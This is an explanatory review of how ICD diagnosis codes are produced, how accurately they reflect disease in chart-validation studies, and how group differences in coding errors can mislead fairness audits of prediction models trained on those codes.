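# Fairness audits of models trained on ICD diagnosis codes, and how well the codes measure health

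## How an illness becomes a code, and what models and audits do with it

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the standard list of short codes that hospitals and clinics use to record what is wrong with their patients. In the current American version, I10 means high blood pressure and E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications. The list goes back to 1893, when the French physician Jacques Bertillon drew up 179 causes of death for statistical use. The American version has held 74,879 codes since 1 October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. Insurers now base payments on the codes, and researchers use them to select patients for studies. Over the past decade or so, computer scientists have also trained models on patients' code histories to predict which illnesses come next.

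A model of this kind learns from recorded diagnosis codes, which are a proxy for whether a patient has the disease. Proxies are often good enough, but if the codes reflect who has the disease less accurately in some groups of patients than in others, a model trained on them may fail those groups. A fairness audit, which compares a model's errors across groups, may miss this failure if it counts only patients with the code as ill.

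### From symptoms to claim

*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) is still the standard account of how a hospital stay is turned into codes. It divides the process into two parts, both of which introduce errors: the "patient trajectory", which is the patient's path from admission to discharge, and the "paper trail", which is the record that staff build up along the way.

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has a spell of dizziness and a numb hand, and both pass within the hour. She may have had a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of blood flow to part of the brain and a warning sign of stroke. The diagnosis depends first on what she reports and what the clinician asks. She may mention the dizziness and forget the hand, or the clinician may not ask. It then depends on what tests can confirm. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could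 confirm a TIA, so clinicians relied on judgement, and they agreed with one another only 57 percent of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was just over 0.40. Cancer is easier to diagnose because a tissue sample is much less ambiguous than a patient's account of a passing symptom. All of these errors arise in the patient trajectory, and coders cannot correct them later.

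Suppose that two months later she has a stroke and goes into hospital. Staff note an admitting diagnosis and add test results as they arrive. At discharge the physician writes a summary that lists her diagnoses in words. In ICD-9, the version then in use, two physicians could correctly describe the same patient in different words and produce different codes: "intracerebral hemorrhage" led to code 431 and "cerebrovascular accident" to code 436. Physicians also leave out diagnoses, and in a study of 1,829 Veterans Administration records from 1985, omissions made up more than 40 percent of physicians' errors. If the summary does not mention this patient's diabetes, the coder may not record it either. The absence of a code for a disease the patient has is called under-coding.

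In an American hospital the physician does not usually choose the codes. A trained coder reads the record after discharge and picks a principal diagnosis, the condition that study showed to be chiefly responsible for the admission, then adds codes for other conditions. Even good coders differ. When eleven experienced coders went through 471 records, knowing that someone would check their work, they disagreed on at least one field in more than half of them. O'Malley and colleagues put names to the typical mistakes:

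- Miscoding includes the use of a vague code, such as 436 for an ill-defined stroke, where the notes support a specific one.
- Resequencing puts the diagnoses in the wrong order, for example respiratory failure ahead of the heart failure that caused it. Most of it is accidental.
- Unbundling gives separate codes to the parts of what is really one diagnosis.
- Upcoding records a graver or better-paid diagnosis than the patient's condition supports. Turning a urinary infection into septicaemia was worth over $2,000 at the time.

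The physician then attests that the codes are right, though how carefully they check depends on the day's workload. Software called a grouper uses the codes to assign a payment category, and the claim goes to the insurer.

Some mismatches between code and disease result from following the coding rules correctly. The American rules are the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), in force since 1 October. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes them jointly with another federal agency, the National Center for Health Statistics. Under these rules, the coder follows the provider's statement that a condition exists and does not apply clinical criteria to it. The same patient can therefore get different codes after seeing two doctors with different thresholds for the same disease, and both records comply. In hospital, an abnormal laboratory result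 gets no code unless the provider notes that it matters, so a patient whose blood tests point to failing kidneys can go home with no kidney diagnosis on file.

Hospitals and clinics code uncertain diagnoses differently. If a hospital physician writes "probable" or "suspected" at discharge, the coder generally records the condition as if it were established. In a clinic, the coder is not allowed to do this and records the symptom instead. The woman with the numb hand saw her doctor in a clinic, so "probable TIA" was coded as dizziness. Had she been a hospital inpatient, it would have been coded as a TIA. In data pooled from both settings, some disease codes therefore record conditions that were only suspected, and some symptom codes belong to patients whose doctors suspected a disease.

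Outside hospitals, coding can work differently. In British general practice, for example, the clinician usually enters the code during the consultation, often from a drop-down menu, so there is no separate coder to make errors, and the clinician's haste matters more. O'Malley and colleagues thought codes were most likely to be accurate when the disease has a clear definition with observable signs, well-qualified physicians document it, and experienced coders work from the full record with codes that are not new. Much of medicine, especially the treatment of mental illness, does not meet these conditions.

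Researchers check codes by comparing them with a reference standard, meaning better evidence of whether the patient had the disease. Many studies use the physician's diagnosis in the chart. This tests the coder's work but assumes the physician's diagnosis is correct. O'Malley and colleagues cite research that found charts unreliable, using standardised patients, who are people trained to present a known case. Error rates published in the 1990s ranged from 0 to 70 percent, partly because studies chose different conditions and reference standards.

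### Why codes carry money

Since October 1983 Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, has paid hospitals by diagnosis. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how payments were calculated for fiscal year 2026. The principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses and any procedures determine each stay's diagnosis group. Most of the 346 base groups split into two or three levels, depending on whether the patient has a complication or an accompanying illness that counts as serious. Medicare multiplies each level's weight by a base rate of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, so the hospital receives $7,277 for a stay with a weight of 1.0, before adjustments for local wages and other factors. If one more secondary diagnosis moves the stay to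 a level with a weight of, say, 1.5, the hospital receives about $10,900. There were 772 groups after the split, and HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* puts the number at 768 from October 2026, so the boundaries that determine how a code affects payment change from year to year.

Private health plans have a financial reason to record more diagnoses. In 2025 they covered 55 percent of eligible Medicare beneficiaries through a program called Medicare Advantage. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) explains that Medicare pays a plan a monthly base rate for each member, multiplied by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded illnesses and also reflects age, sex, disability and poverty. If a newly recorded diagnosis raises the score from 1.0 to 1.2, a payment of $1,000 becomes $1,200, whether or not the member costs more to treat.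 Coding intensity, the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for patients in a given state of health, is higher in private plans than in traditional Medicare. One reason MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives is that doctors in traditional Medicare have less to gain from a full list and may not report every diagnosis. Another is fraud, and MedPAC says that the data often do not allow anyone to separate the reasons.

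Regulators change the rules in response to this, and coding then changes in response to the new rules. Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), diagnoses that a plan found by reviewing charts and did not link to a particular visit will no longer raise risk scores from 2027, except for members who have switched from one plan organisation to another. CMS still expects coding trends to raise scores by 2.50 percent on average that year. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, point out that facilities have incentives to under-report some outcomes as well as to over-report others.

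### How a sequential model reads a patient

A sequential model takes a patient's visits in order of time and predicts what comes next. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) has the usual notation: a patient is a sequence V = (v₁, …, v_T), where each visit v_t contains one or more ICD codes. The woman with the stroke might look like this, if her discharge summary left out the diabetes:

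| Visit | What she had | Codes on file |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, clinic, March | High blood pressure, type 2 diabetes | I10, E11.9 |
| v₂, clinic, September | Probable TIA, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes | R42 (dizziness), I10, E11.9 |
| v₃, hospital, November | Stroke, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes | I63.9 (stroke from a blocked artery), I10 |

The model receives only the right-hand column. It uses v₁ and v₂ to compute a probability for every code in its vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the codes at v₃. A common penalty, cross-entropy, is −log p for a code that appears and −log(1 − p) for a code that does not, where p is the probability the model gave. If the model gave diabetes a probability of 0.8 at the third visit, the penalty is 1.61 because the code is missing, compared with 0.22 if it had been recorded. Training then adjusts the model towards a lower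 probability of diabetes for patients like her, even though she still has it.

Most of this work uses one of two kinds of neural network, recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network goes through the visits one at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each visit. It predicts the next visit from the latest summary, so it can use a detail from an early visit only if every later update has preserved it. A transformer, the design used in chatbots, processes the whole history together and computes how much weight to give each earlier item. It can therefore connect a diagnosis directly with one from ten years before. A separate signal gives it the order, date or age.

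In *Doctor AI*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) built an early and influential recurrent model, which *FairLens* (2020) later audited. They had records of 263,706 primary care patients in California, with an average of 54.61 visits each and 3.22 codes per visit, and merged the detailed diagnosis codes into 1,183 broader categories. The model predicted the diagnoses and drugs of the next visit and the time until it. They scored it by top-k recall, the share of the codes at the next visit that were among the model's k most probable guesses. For diagnoses, recall reached 79 percent with 30 guesses. Choi and colleagues compared this to a doctor drawing up a list of likely diagnoses, and described the network's running summary as the patient's status. In both descriptions they assumed that the codes are the illnesses, but the 79 percent measures agreement with later entries in the record.

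Newer designs differ mainly in how they handle a visit. *DT-BEHRT* (2026) treats the codes within a visit as unordered, since their time stamps may not match the true order of events. The model in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) averages all the codes of a visit into one item and adds the time elapsed. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts everything recorded at the next visit, but its training gives less weight to codes the patient has already had many times. Without a correction like this, a model can score well by repeating a chronic patient's old codes.

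Delphi-2M drops repeat diagnoses and represents each person as a list of broad ICD-10 codes, each with the age at which it was first recorded. From this list it estimates the daily rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort, and tested it on 1.93 million Danes. Its average AUC was 0.76. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who goes on to get the diagnosis above a random person who does not, and 0.5 is guessing. For diabetes, a single blood marker of past sugar levels predicted the disease better than the whole code history.

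A first code is tricky to forecast because its date records when somebody noticed the illness. O'Malley and colleagues considered codes more trustworthy for counting who has a disease than for counting new cases, which is closer to what a next-diagnosis model attempts. Gaps in the record are also ambiguous, since they can mean good health or no contact with a doctor. Shmatko and colleagues filled long gaps with artificial "no event" markers, about one every five years.

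### How to measure accuracy and fairness

Accuracy measures come from a table of four counts. Imagine a model that flags some of 1,000 patients as likely to have a disease, and a perfect reference standard that establishes who has it:

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags, 90 of 900, or 10 percent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 80 of 170, or 47 percent. The same measures describe the accuracy of a code if "flagged" is replaced with "carries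 the code".

A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20 percent risk, about 20 in 100 have the disease, and likewise for other levels of risk. In the table, 47 percent of the flagged patients are ill, so if the model had given them an average risk of 60 percent, it would have overestimated their risk.

Fairness auditors fill in a separate table for each group and compare the results. Groups may be defined by race, sex, age, income or insurance; Chen and colleagues give the example of sensitivity in rural and urban patients. They also warn that a high AUC can mask weak sensitivity, and that one overall figure does not describe a model's effect on different groups. The result of an audit also depends on which measure is compared. Suppose the disease is twice as common in another group of 1,000, and the model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate. It now flags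 160 of 200 ill patients and 80 of 800 healthy ones, so its PPV is 67 percent instead of 47. An auditor who compares sensitivity finds the groups equal, while one who compares PPV finds a gap of 20 percentage points. Both findings are correct, so auditors should state which measure they used.

### Input, label and yardstick

All of these calculations assumed that someone knew who was ill. In practice, a code can stand in for that knowledge as the yardstick by which an auditor decides whether the model was right. In the same project, a code can also be an input, part of the history from which the model predicts, or the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. In the three-visit example, the dizziness code at v₂ is an input. The code set at v₃ is the label if the woman is in the training data, and the yardstick if she is among the patients held back for testing.

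If clinics regularly record TIAs as dizziness, a model can learn that dizziness together with high blood pressure tends to precede a stroke, and its forecast may be accurate even though the code is wrong. Records also contain information about patients' care, which can help prediction. Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. But a model that has learned one set of coding habits will make errors for patients whose clinics code differently, and for all patients once a payment rule changes those habits.

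Errors in the label are more serious, because the label alone defines the disease for the model. Suppose 10 percent of patients in each of two groups have an illness, and codes capture 90 percent of the cases in group A but only 60 percent in group B, with no false codes in either. A model that can tell the groups apart and fits its labels perfectly will predict an average risk of 9 percent in A and 6 percent in B. More data of the same kind will make these estimates more precise without correcting them. This is label bias, a gap between the label and the outcome of interest that differs between groups. If the predictions are used to allocate extra care, group B will get less of it for the same illness.

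Errors in the codes used to audit a model change the audit's result but not the model's predictions. An auditor who checks this model against the codes finds that it predicts the recorded rates exactly, 9 percent in group A and 6 percent in group B. The auditor reports good calibration in both groups, though the true rate in each is 10 percent and the model understates the risk in B by 40 percent. A better model, trained on expert review of the charts, would predict the true 10 percent for both groups. Checked against the same codes, it would appear to overestimate the risk slightly in A and badly in B, and the auditor would judge the accurate model to be the unfair one.

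## Chart reviews: how often codes match disease

To find out how often codes are wrong, researchers usually check them against patients' charts. In these validation studies, experts read the charts of a sample of patients and decide who had the disease, and the researchers count how often the codes match. Most studies find that a patient with the code probably has the disease, but they differ widely on what share of patients with the disease have the code.

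### How a validation study works

Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, checked the accuracy of E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, in the region's public hospitals. They drew 800 admissions with the code and 800 without it, matched on age and sex, and could analyse 1,568. Two reviewers read each patient's record up to the day of discharge without knowing whether the admission had the code, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a patient as diabetic only if blood tests met the American Diabetes Association's criteria, so a doctor's note or a prescription alone was not enough.

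Among admissions with the code, 94.2 percent of patients had diabetes, which is the PPV. Among those without it, 94.0 percent did not, after an adjustment for age and sex. This second figure is the negative predictive value (NPV). Sensitivity takes another step, because the researchers had read about one in 1,200 of the coded admissions but only one in 4,800 of the others. They had to scale both samples back up to the full ten years of discharges, which gives roughly these numbers:

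| | Has type 2 diabetes | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E11 on file | 865,000 | 53,000 | 918,000 |
| No E11 | 226,000 | 3,558,000 | 3,784,000 |

The hospitals coded 865,000 of 1,091,000 diabetes admissions, a sensitivity of 79.3 percent. An uncoded patient was very unlikely to have diabetes, but uncoded admissions outnumbered coded ones four to one, so the missed cases added up to one in five diabetes admissions.

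Researchers who review only a sample of charts can badly overestimate sensitivity if they don't scale their counts up to all the patients. Statisticians call this error verification bias. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a rule based on the record flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers read 50 flagged charts and 50 unflagged ones, and find the disease in 49 of the flagged charts and 3 of the unflagged. Dividing 49 by 52 gives a sensitivity of 94 percent. But the 3 cases stand for 60 among the 1,000 unflagged patients, and the 49 stand for 98 among the 100 flagged, so the correct sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62 percent. The PPV is 98 percent either way.

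Many studies review only the charts of coded patients, so they can report a PPV but can't estimate sensitivity, which also requires finding patients who are ill but have no code. They usually do this because reviewing a large enough random sample would cost too much. If a disease affects 2 percent of patients, a random sample of 500 charts will contain about ten cases. Bhasin and colleagues calculate that if the code caught nine of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and birth records*, which checked Japanese insurance claims for children, reported only PPVs for this reason.

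### The results of 280 studies

Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, brought together 280 validation studies covering almost every chapter of the ICD. The studies were too different to average, so the review gives interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the results:

| Measure | Interquartile range (percent) | Studies that reported it |
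|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44.0 to 91.4 | 195 |
| Specificity | 90.0 to 99.6 | 164 |
| PPV | 59.4 to 91.1 | 250 |
| NPV | 90.0 to 99.5 | 129 |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that codes have moderate to high accuracy in identifying people with a disease and high to very high accuracy in identifying people without it. Researchers can often use codes alone to find a group of patients who mostly have a certain disease. In a quarter of the studies, more than 91 percent of patients coded as having a disease had it.

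The high specificity is easy to achieve because most patients do not have any given disease. A code that nobody ever used would have a specificity of 100 percent. In a quarter of the studies that measured sensitivity, the codes missed more than half of the cases. When a model learns from codes, the positive labels are therefore usually correct, but a large share of the people who have the disease can be labeled as not having it.

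Sensitivity also depends on the kind of disease. For cancers, sensitivity in the middle half of the studies ranged from 70.4 to 99.9 percent, as one would expect, since a tissue sample can confirm cancer. The middle half ranged from 18.4 to 93.6 percent for endocrine and metabolic diseases, which include diabetes, though this is based on only seven studies. For infections, it ranged from 29.0 to 82.5 percent.

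Campbell and colleagues judged the reference standard to be at high risk of bias in 125 of the studies (44.6 percent), and patient selection in 18.2 percent. Two thirds of the studies came from the United States and Canada, and only two, from Malaysia and Thailand, came from outside high-income countries. The review left out symptom codes, so it does not cover cases like the TIA that a clinic recorded as dizziness.

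### What makes a code more or less accurate

Diabetes codes matched charts better in Ontario than in Madrid. Colacci, Raissi and colleagues (2024), in *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes*, compared codes with charts at eight hospitals and found a sensitivity of 95.9 percent when they accepted a diabetes code in any position on the record, and 80.3 percent when they accepted it only as the main diagnosis. Some drop is expected, because most people with diabetes are hospitalized for something else. But 80.3 percent is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that a complication of diabetes was the main diagnosis in only 7.5 percent of admissions with a diabetes code, since a search limited to main diagnoses should then have missed most of the cases.

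The 95.9 percent sensitivity may also be slightly too high. Of the 650 charts the team reviewed, 57 percent belonged to patients with diabetes, while 31 percent of all admissions had a diabetes code. If the sample contained too many coded patients, scaling it up as the Madrid team did would give a sensitivity of about 93 percent.

Part of the remaining gap between Ontario and Madrid probably comes from what each team counted as diabetes. The Ontario reviewers accepted a doctor's diagnosis, a diabetes drug taken at home or a high HbA1c (a blood marker of past sugar levels). They looked mainly in the records from the admission, which coders also use. The Madrid reviewers searched years of hospital and primary care records, so they could find diabetes that nobody had mentioned during the stay.

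Coders are more likely to miss an illness that played little part in the admission. *Postoperative complications following colectomy for ulcerative colitis* examined patients who had part or all of the colon removed. Codes identified 37 percent of those with any serious accompanying illness, but 63 percent of those whose illness was active when they were admitted. They identified 21 percent of patients with chronic lung disease.

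Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, often begins after the patient has arrived at the hospital. Galanis, Goshtasebi and colleagues (2023), in *Developing International Classification of Disease code definitions*, studied 11 patients from the kidney registry of a children's hospital in Vancouver and found that the codes had a sensitivity of 43 to 44 percent. With so few charts, the confidence intervals ran from roughly 10 to 80 percent, so the study shows that the codes miss cases but not how many. It is more informative about why codes were missing. Five of the uncoded children had come in for something else and developed the injury in hospital, and two had a code for chronic kidney disease instead.

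Galanis and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the reference standard. They measured PPV in a different hospital, among adults whose charts they had picked by code. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, the PPV was 92.5 percent when they compared the code with the physician's diagnosis and 68 percent when they compared it with a list of clinical criteria. For acute kidney injury, the PPV was lower when they used the physician's diagnosis (81 percent) than when they used the criteria (100 percent).

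Accuracy also changes over time. For *Administrative health data validity*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2024) had nurses review Calgary charts from 2003, 2015 and 2022 for the same 17 conditions. The highest sensitivity for any condition was about 85 percent in 2003 and 2015 and 90 percent in 2022. The lowest was 39.6 percent in 2003, 1.3 percent in 2015 and 3.0 percent in 2022. Accuracy for diabetes held steady, and Pan and colleagues note that accuracy lasted best for certain conditions that coders are required to record. They suspect that it fell for the rest because hospitals had more patients and coders had less time. An older study, *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time*, found that median sensitivity for 17 conditions rose from 36.5 percent in 1999 to 42.8 percent in 2003, after hospitals had adopted ICD-10. A model trained on twenty years of records may therefore be learning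 from codes whose accuracy changed over that period.

### One code or two

Researchers often try to filter out false codes by requiring a second code in their phenotype definition, the rule for deciding from the record who counts as having a disease. For 24 of the 30 conditions in its Chronic Conditions Data Warehouse, CMS requires one code from a hospital stay or two from outpatient visits within two years.

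Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, tested how much requiring a second code helps, using the records of 780,873 adults at UCLA Health in Los Angeles from 2013 to 2019. For each of 23 chronic conditions, they reviewed the charts of 20 patients with at least one code and 20 with at least two. The average PPV was 90 percent with one code and 94 percent with two. But requiring two codes excluded 38 percent of the patients on average, from 17 percent for blood cancers to 65 percent for colon polyps.

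Together, these averages suggest that requiring a second code excludes many more real cases than false ones. Out of 100 patients with at least one code, about 90 have the disease. Requiring two codes leaves 62 patients, of whom about 58 have it, so the rule removes about 32 real cases and 6 false ones.

Changing the rule may still be worthwhile for a few conditions. The PPV for substance use disorders rose from 75 to 100 percent. Some of the false codes for these disorders came from drug screens that detected prescribed medicines for attention deficit disorder. The PPV stayed at 75 percent for osteoporosis and fell from 79 to 68 percent for aortic aneurysm, though that fall is probably due to chance in samples of 20.

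Many of the false codes arose because the software at UCLA requires a diagnosis with every test order, and the ICD has no code for a disease that is still under investigation. A doctor who orders a bone scan may therefore enter osteoporosis before anyone knows the result. *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a more extreme finding. In data from All of Us, a large American research programme, very few patients had both a code for valley fever, a fungal infection, and the symptoms and test results that would confirm it. The same was true of heart attack. The study ignored the order of events, and a result can be missing from a file because another clinic did the test, so the real overlap may be larger.

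Kang and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 80 percent for every condition under the one-code rule. These figures are probably too high, because they chose the charts by code and do not describe adjusting the results to represent all patients. The overestimate could be large for colon polyps, for example. About 5 percent of patients had a polyp code, and reviewers found polyps in 13 percent of the uncoded patients they checked. If that rate held for everyone without the code, sensitivity would be about 29 percent. The true figure is probably higher, since the uncoded patients in the sample all had another chronic condition on file and so were probably older and sicker than average.

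Codes become more complete as visits add up. *Accuracy of Computerized Outpatient Diagnoses in a VA General Medicine Clinic* followed 148 veterans over two years and found that, for eight of nine diagnoses, codes identified more than 80 percent of cases. By the same logic, a patient who sees a doctor once a year has fewer chances to receive a first or second code.

### Missing codes in MIMIC

Much of the research on medical prediction uses MIMIC, a free database of patients from a Boston hospital. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers intensive care from 2001 to 2012. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (*Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, 2020) looked for diagnoses that the hospital had written down but not coded. They estimated that having two coders recheck all 52,726 admissions would cost about $316,000 and take 115 weeks, so they used software instead. It extracted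 the diagnoses listed in each discharge summary, converted them into codes and compared these with the codes on file.

For each of the ten most common codes, between 0 and 35 percent of occurrences appeared to be missing. For high blood pressure, the most common, the software found 3,312 apparent omissions, or 16 percent. A qualified coder and a doctoral student checked a sample of the codes the software suggested and judged 88 percent of them correct.

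Omissions were more frequent when the list of diagnoses was longer (a correlation of 0.50). Some of this is expected, since a longer list gives more chances for a miss, but the number of codes on file barely rose with the length of the list (a correlation of 0.17). The patients with the most illnesses may therefore have the least complete codes. If a model correctly predicts high blood pressure for one of the 3,312 patients, the usual scoring will count the prediction as an error.

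These percentages are rough. Some of the software's suggestions were false alarms, for instance where a coder had used a more specific code for septicaemia than the summary did. But the software also read only one part of the summary, so it missed illnesses mentioned elsewhere. Outsiders face another problem with the newer MIMIC-IV. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that the hospital's coders had the full chart, while the public release contains only the discharge summaries. A code with no support in the released text may be wrong, or its evidence may be in an unreleased document.

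For *MDACE* (2023), professional coders marked the evidence for each code in MIMIC charts. In many cases one coder found evidence that another had overlooked, and both then agreed that it should be included.

### When the chart is wrong

In *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems*, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) used 45 unannounced standardised patients to catch both doctors' and coders' mistakes at two Veterans Administration clinics and a private medical centre. Each patient presented one of four common conditions. After 348 visits, the researchers traced each diagnosis from the doctor's notes to the paper form and then to the database.

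The database had the correct main diagnosis for 57 percent of the visits. The doctor had got the diagnosis wrong in 13 percent, the form was missing in 8 percent, and someone had entered the wrong data in 22 percent. (These last three figures must be shares of visits, since they add up to 100 with the 57, though the abstract calls them shares of the errors.) Secondary diagnoses were correct only 27 percent of the time.

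If coders copied the doctors' wrong diagnoses, a reviewer who checked the codes for the same visits against the doctors' notes would have counted those 13 percent as correct and reported an accuracy of 70 percent instead of 57. The visits took place in 2002 and covered only four conditions, so neither number should be applied to clinics today.

Charts also leave out much of what happened, and a reviewer cannot use a symptom or an examination that the doctor never wrote down. *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000), an earlier experiment with actors, compared charts from 160 visits with checklists that the actors filled in. The charts included 70 percent of the necessary care that the actors reported.

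Reviewers can also read the same chart differently. For *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026) had an emergency physician and a nurse researcher grade the codes from 300 visits in Tasmania on a five-level scale. The two reviewers chose the same level for 69.3 percent, with a kappa of 0.52, although both could see the code they were grading. The study excluded the 92 visits on which they disagreed, which were probably the harder ones. Of the remaining 208 codes, 66.8 percent were correct and 4.3 percent clearly wrong. Most of the others were too general, or had too little documentation to judge.

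An incomplete chart can make codes look less accurate than they are. In the Vancouver study, three patients had a code for Miller Fisher syndrome, a rare variant of Guillain-Barré. Their doctors had diagnosed all three with it, but two of the charts lacked nerve test results, so only one case met the clinical criteria and the PPV was 33 percent. The Madrid team may have lowered its PPV in the same way by not accepting diagnoses without blood tests.

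Undiagnosed disease makes codes look more sensitive in a chart review than they are. Suppose 100 people have a disease, doctors have diagnosed 80 of them, and coders have recorded 72. A reviewer who looks for diagnoses in the charts will find 80 cases and report a sensitivity of 90 percent, but the true sensitivity is 72 percent. Laboratory results can reveal some of the other 20 cases, but only if somebody ordered the test. The Ontario reviewers counted a high HbA1c as diabetes even where no doctor had made the diagnosis, but the hospitals had measured HbA1c in only 12.9 percent of patients during their stay.

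## Whether coding errors differ between groups of patients

If codes miss more cases in one group of patients than in another, the first group looks healthier than it is relative to the second. A model trained on codes that missed one case in five in every group would be less accurate, but it would underestimate everyone's risk by about the same proportion and so would not favour any group.

In *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits*, Edgcomb, Olde Loohuis and colleagues (2024) had reviewers read the notes of 2,702 young patients who had come to an emergency department in a Los Angeles university health system with a mental health problem. The visit involved suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt or self-harm for 47.6 percent of patients aged 6 to 12 and for the same share of those aged 13 to 17. But only 32 percent of the younger group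 had a suicide-related code or a suicide-related complaint noted on arrival, compared with 42 percent of the older group. Anyone who relied on these entries would wrongly conclude that the younger patients were less often suicidal.

Differences in coding errors between groups can arise at four points. Some patients never see a doctor about the illness, and others see a doctor who does not order the test that would reveal it. Clinicians may diagnose the same symptoms differently in different patients. Two patients whose notes describe the same illness may also end up with different codes. Chart reviews are good at detecting only the last of these, so even if a review finds the codes equally accurate in two groups, they may still miss more illness in one of them.

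### Suicidal children without a suicide code

Edgcomb's team has published three studies of emergency visits in this health system. The visits come from overlapping years, so the studies are more like one expanding project than three independent confirmations.

For the first, Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, clinicians reviewed 600 visits by patients aged 10 to 17 and judged 284 to be suicide-related. Diagnosis codes missed 82 of these according to the paper's text and 85 according to its results table, so 29 or 30 percent. False codes were very rare, at 4 among the other 316 visits. The team had deliberately picked a larger share of the visits with a suicide-related code or complaint, but reports that adjusting for this made little difference. The results table gives these figures by group:

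| Group | Suicide-related visits | With a suicide-related code (percent) | With a code or a complaint (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 123 | 63 | 69 |
| Girls | 161 | 75 | 84 |
| Aged 10 to 12 | 59 | 56 | 66 |
| Aged 13 to 15 | 116 | 78 | 86 |
| Aged 16 to 17 | 109 | 70 | 74 |
| Asian | 15 | 80 | 87 |
| Black | 31 | 68 | 74 |
| Hispanic | 69 | 64 | 74 |
| White | 148 | 72 | 78 |

When the team counted either a code or a complaint, the gaps between boys and girls and between the youngest patients and those aged 13 to 15 were statistically significant. The differences by race and ethnicity were not significant, but this is weak evidence that the codes work equally well across those groups. With only 31 suicide-related visits by Black patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the codes' sensitivity in that group ran from 51 to 84 percent.

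The 2024 study was large enough to look at younger children. A code or complaint identified 59 percent of suicide-related visits at ages 6 to 9, 69 percent at 10 to 12, 88 percent at 13 to 15 and 83 percent at 16 to 17. Specificity was at least 97 percent at every age. Edgcomb and colleagues give the example of a preteen who runs into traffic and says he wants to die, but whose visit might be coded as an unspecified injury or an impulse control disorder.

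They also report that clinicians recorded suicide-related codes and complaints less often for Black and Hispanic patients than for others. The evidence is less direct here, because the main results by race are AUCs rather than sensitivities. A model given only the codes, the complaints and basic demographic data reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black and for Hispanic patients and 0.90 for white patients. Some of that gap probably comes from age, since the model did worse on children under 13, who made up 40 percent of the Black patients and 31 percent of the white patients. Within that age group, the AUCs were 0.791 for Black, 0.812 for Hispanic and 0.815 for white children, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The gap for Hispanic patients was larger among teenagers (0.896, against 0.927 for white teenagers). For suicide-related codes, the evidence of a difference by age and sex is firmer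 than the evidence of one by race. Other codes, such as I10 (hypertension) or E11 (type 2 diabetes), would need their own studies.

The third study, *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested whether other data in the record could close the gaps. It used 3,828 visits from 2017 to 2019, with 28,861 clinical notes. Two annotators labelled every visit and agreed on 96.5 percent of them, and child psychiatrists settled the rest. The team used 724 visits to develop ways of scoring the notes by computer, and the other 3,104 to train and test ten models of the same type that differed only in their input data.

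The AUC with codes and complaints alone was 0.865 overall, but it was 0.903 for girls aged 6 to 12, 0.753 for boys of that age, and 0.684 for Hispanic boys of that age. It was also lower than overall for patients with autism (0.736) and for those with an intellectual disability (0.568), though the group with an intellectual disability was so small that its AUC is hard to distinguish from guessing.

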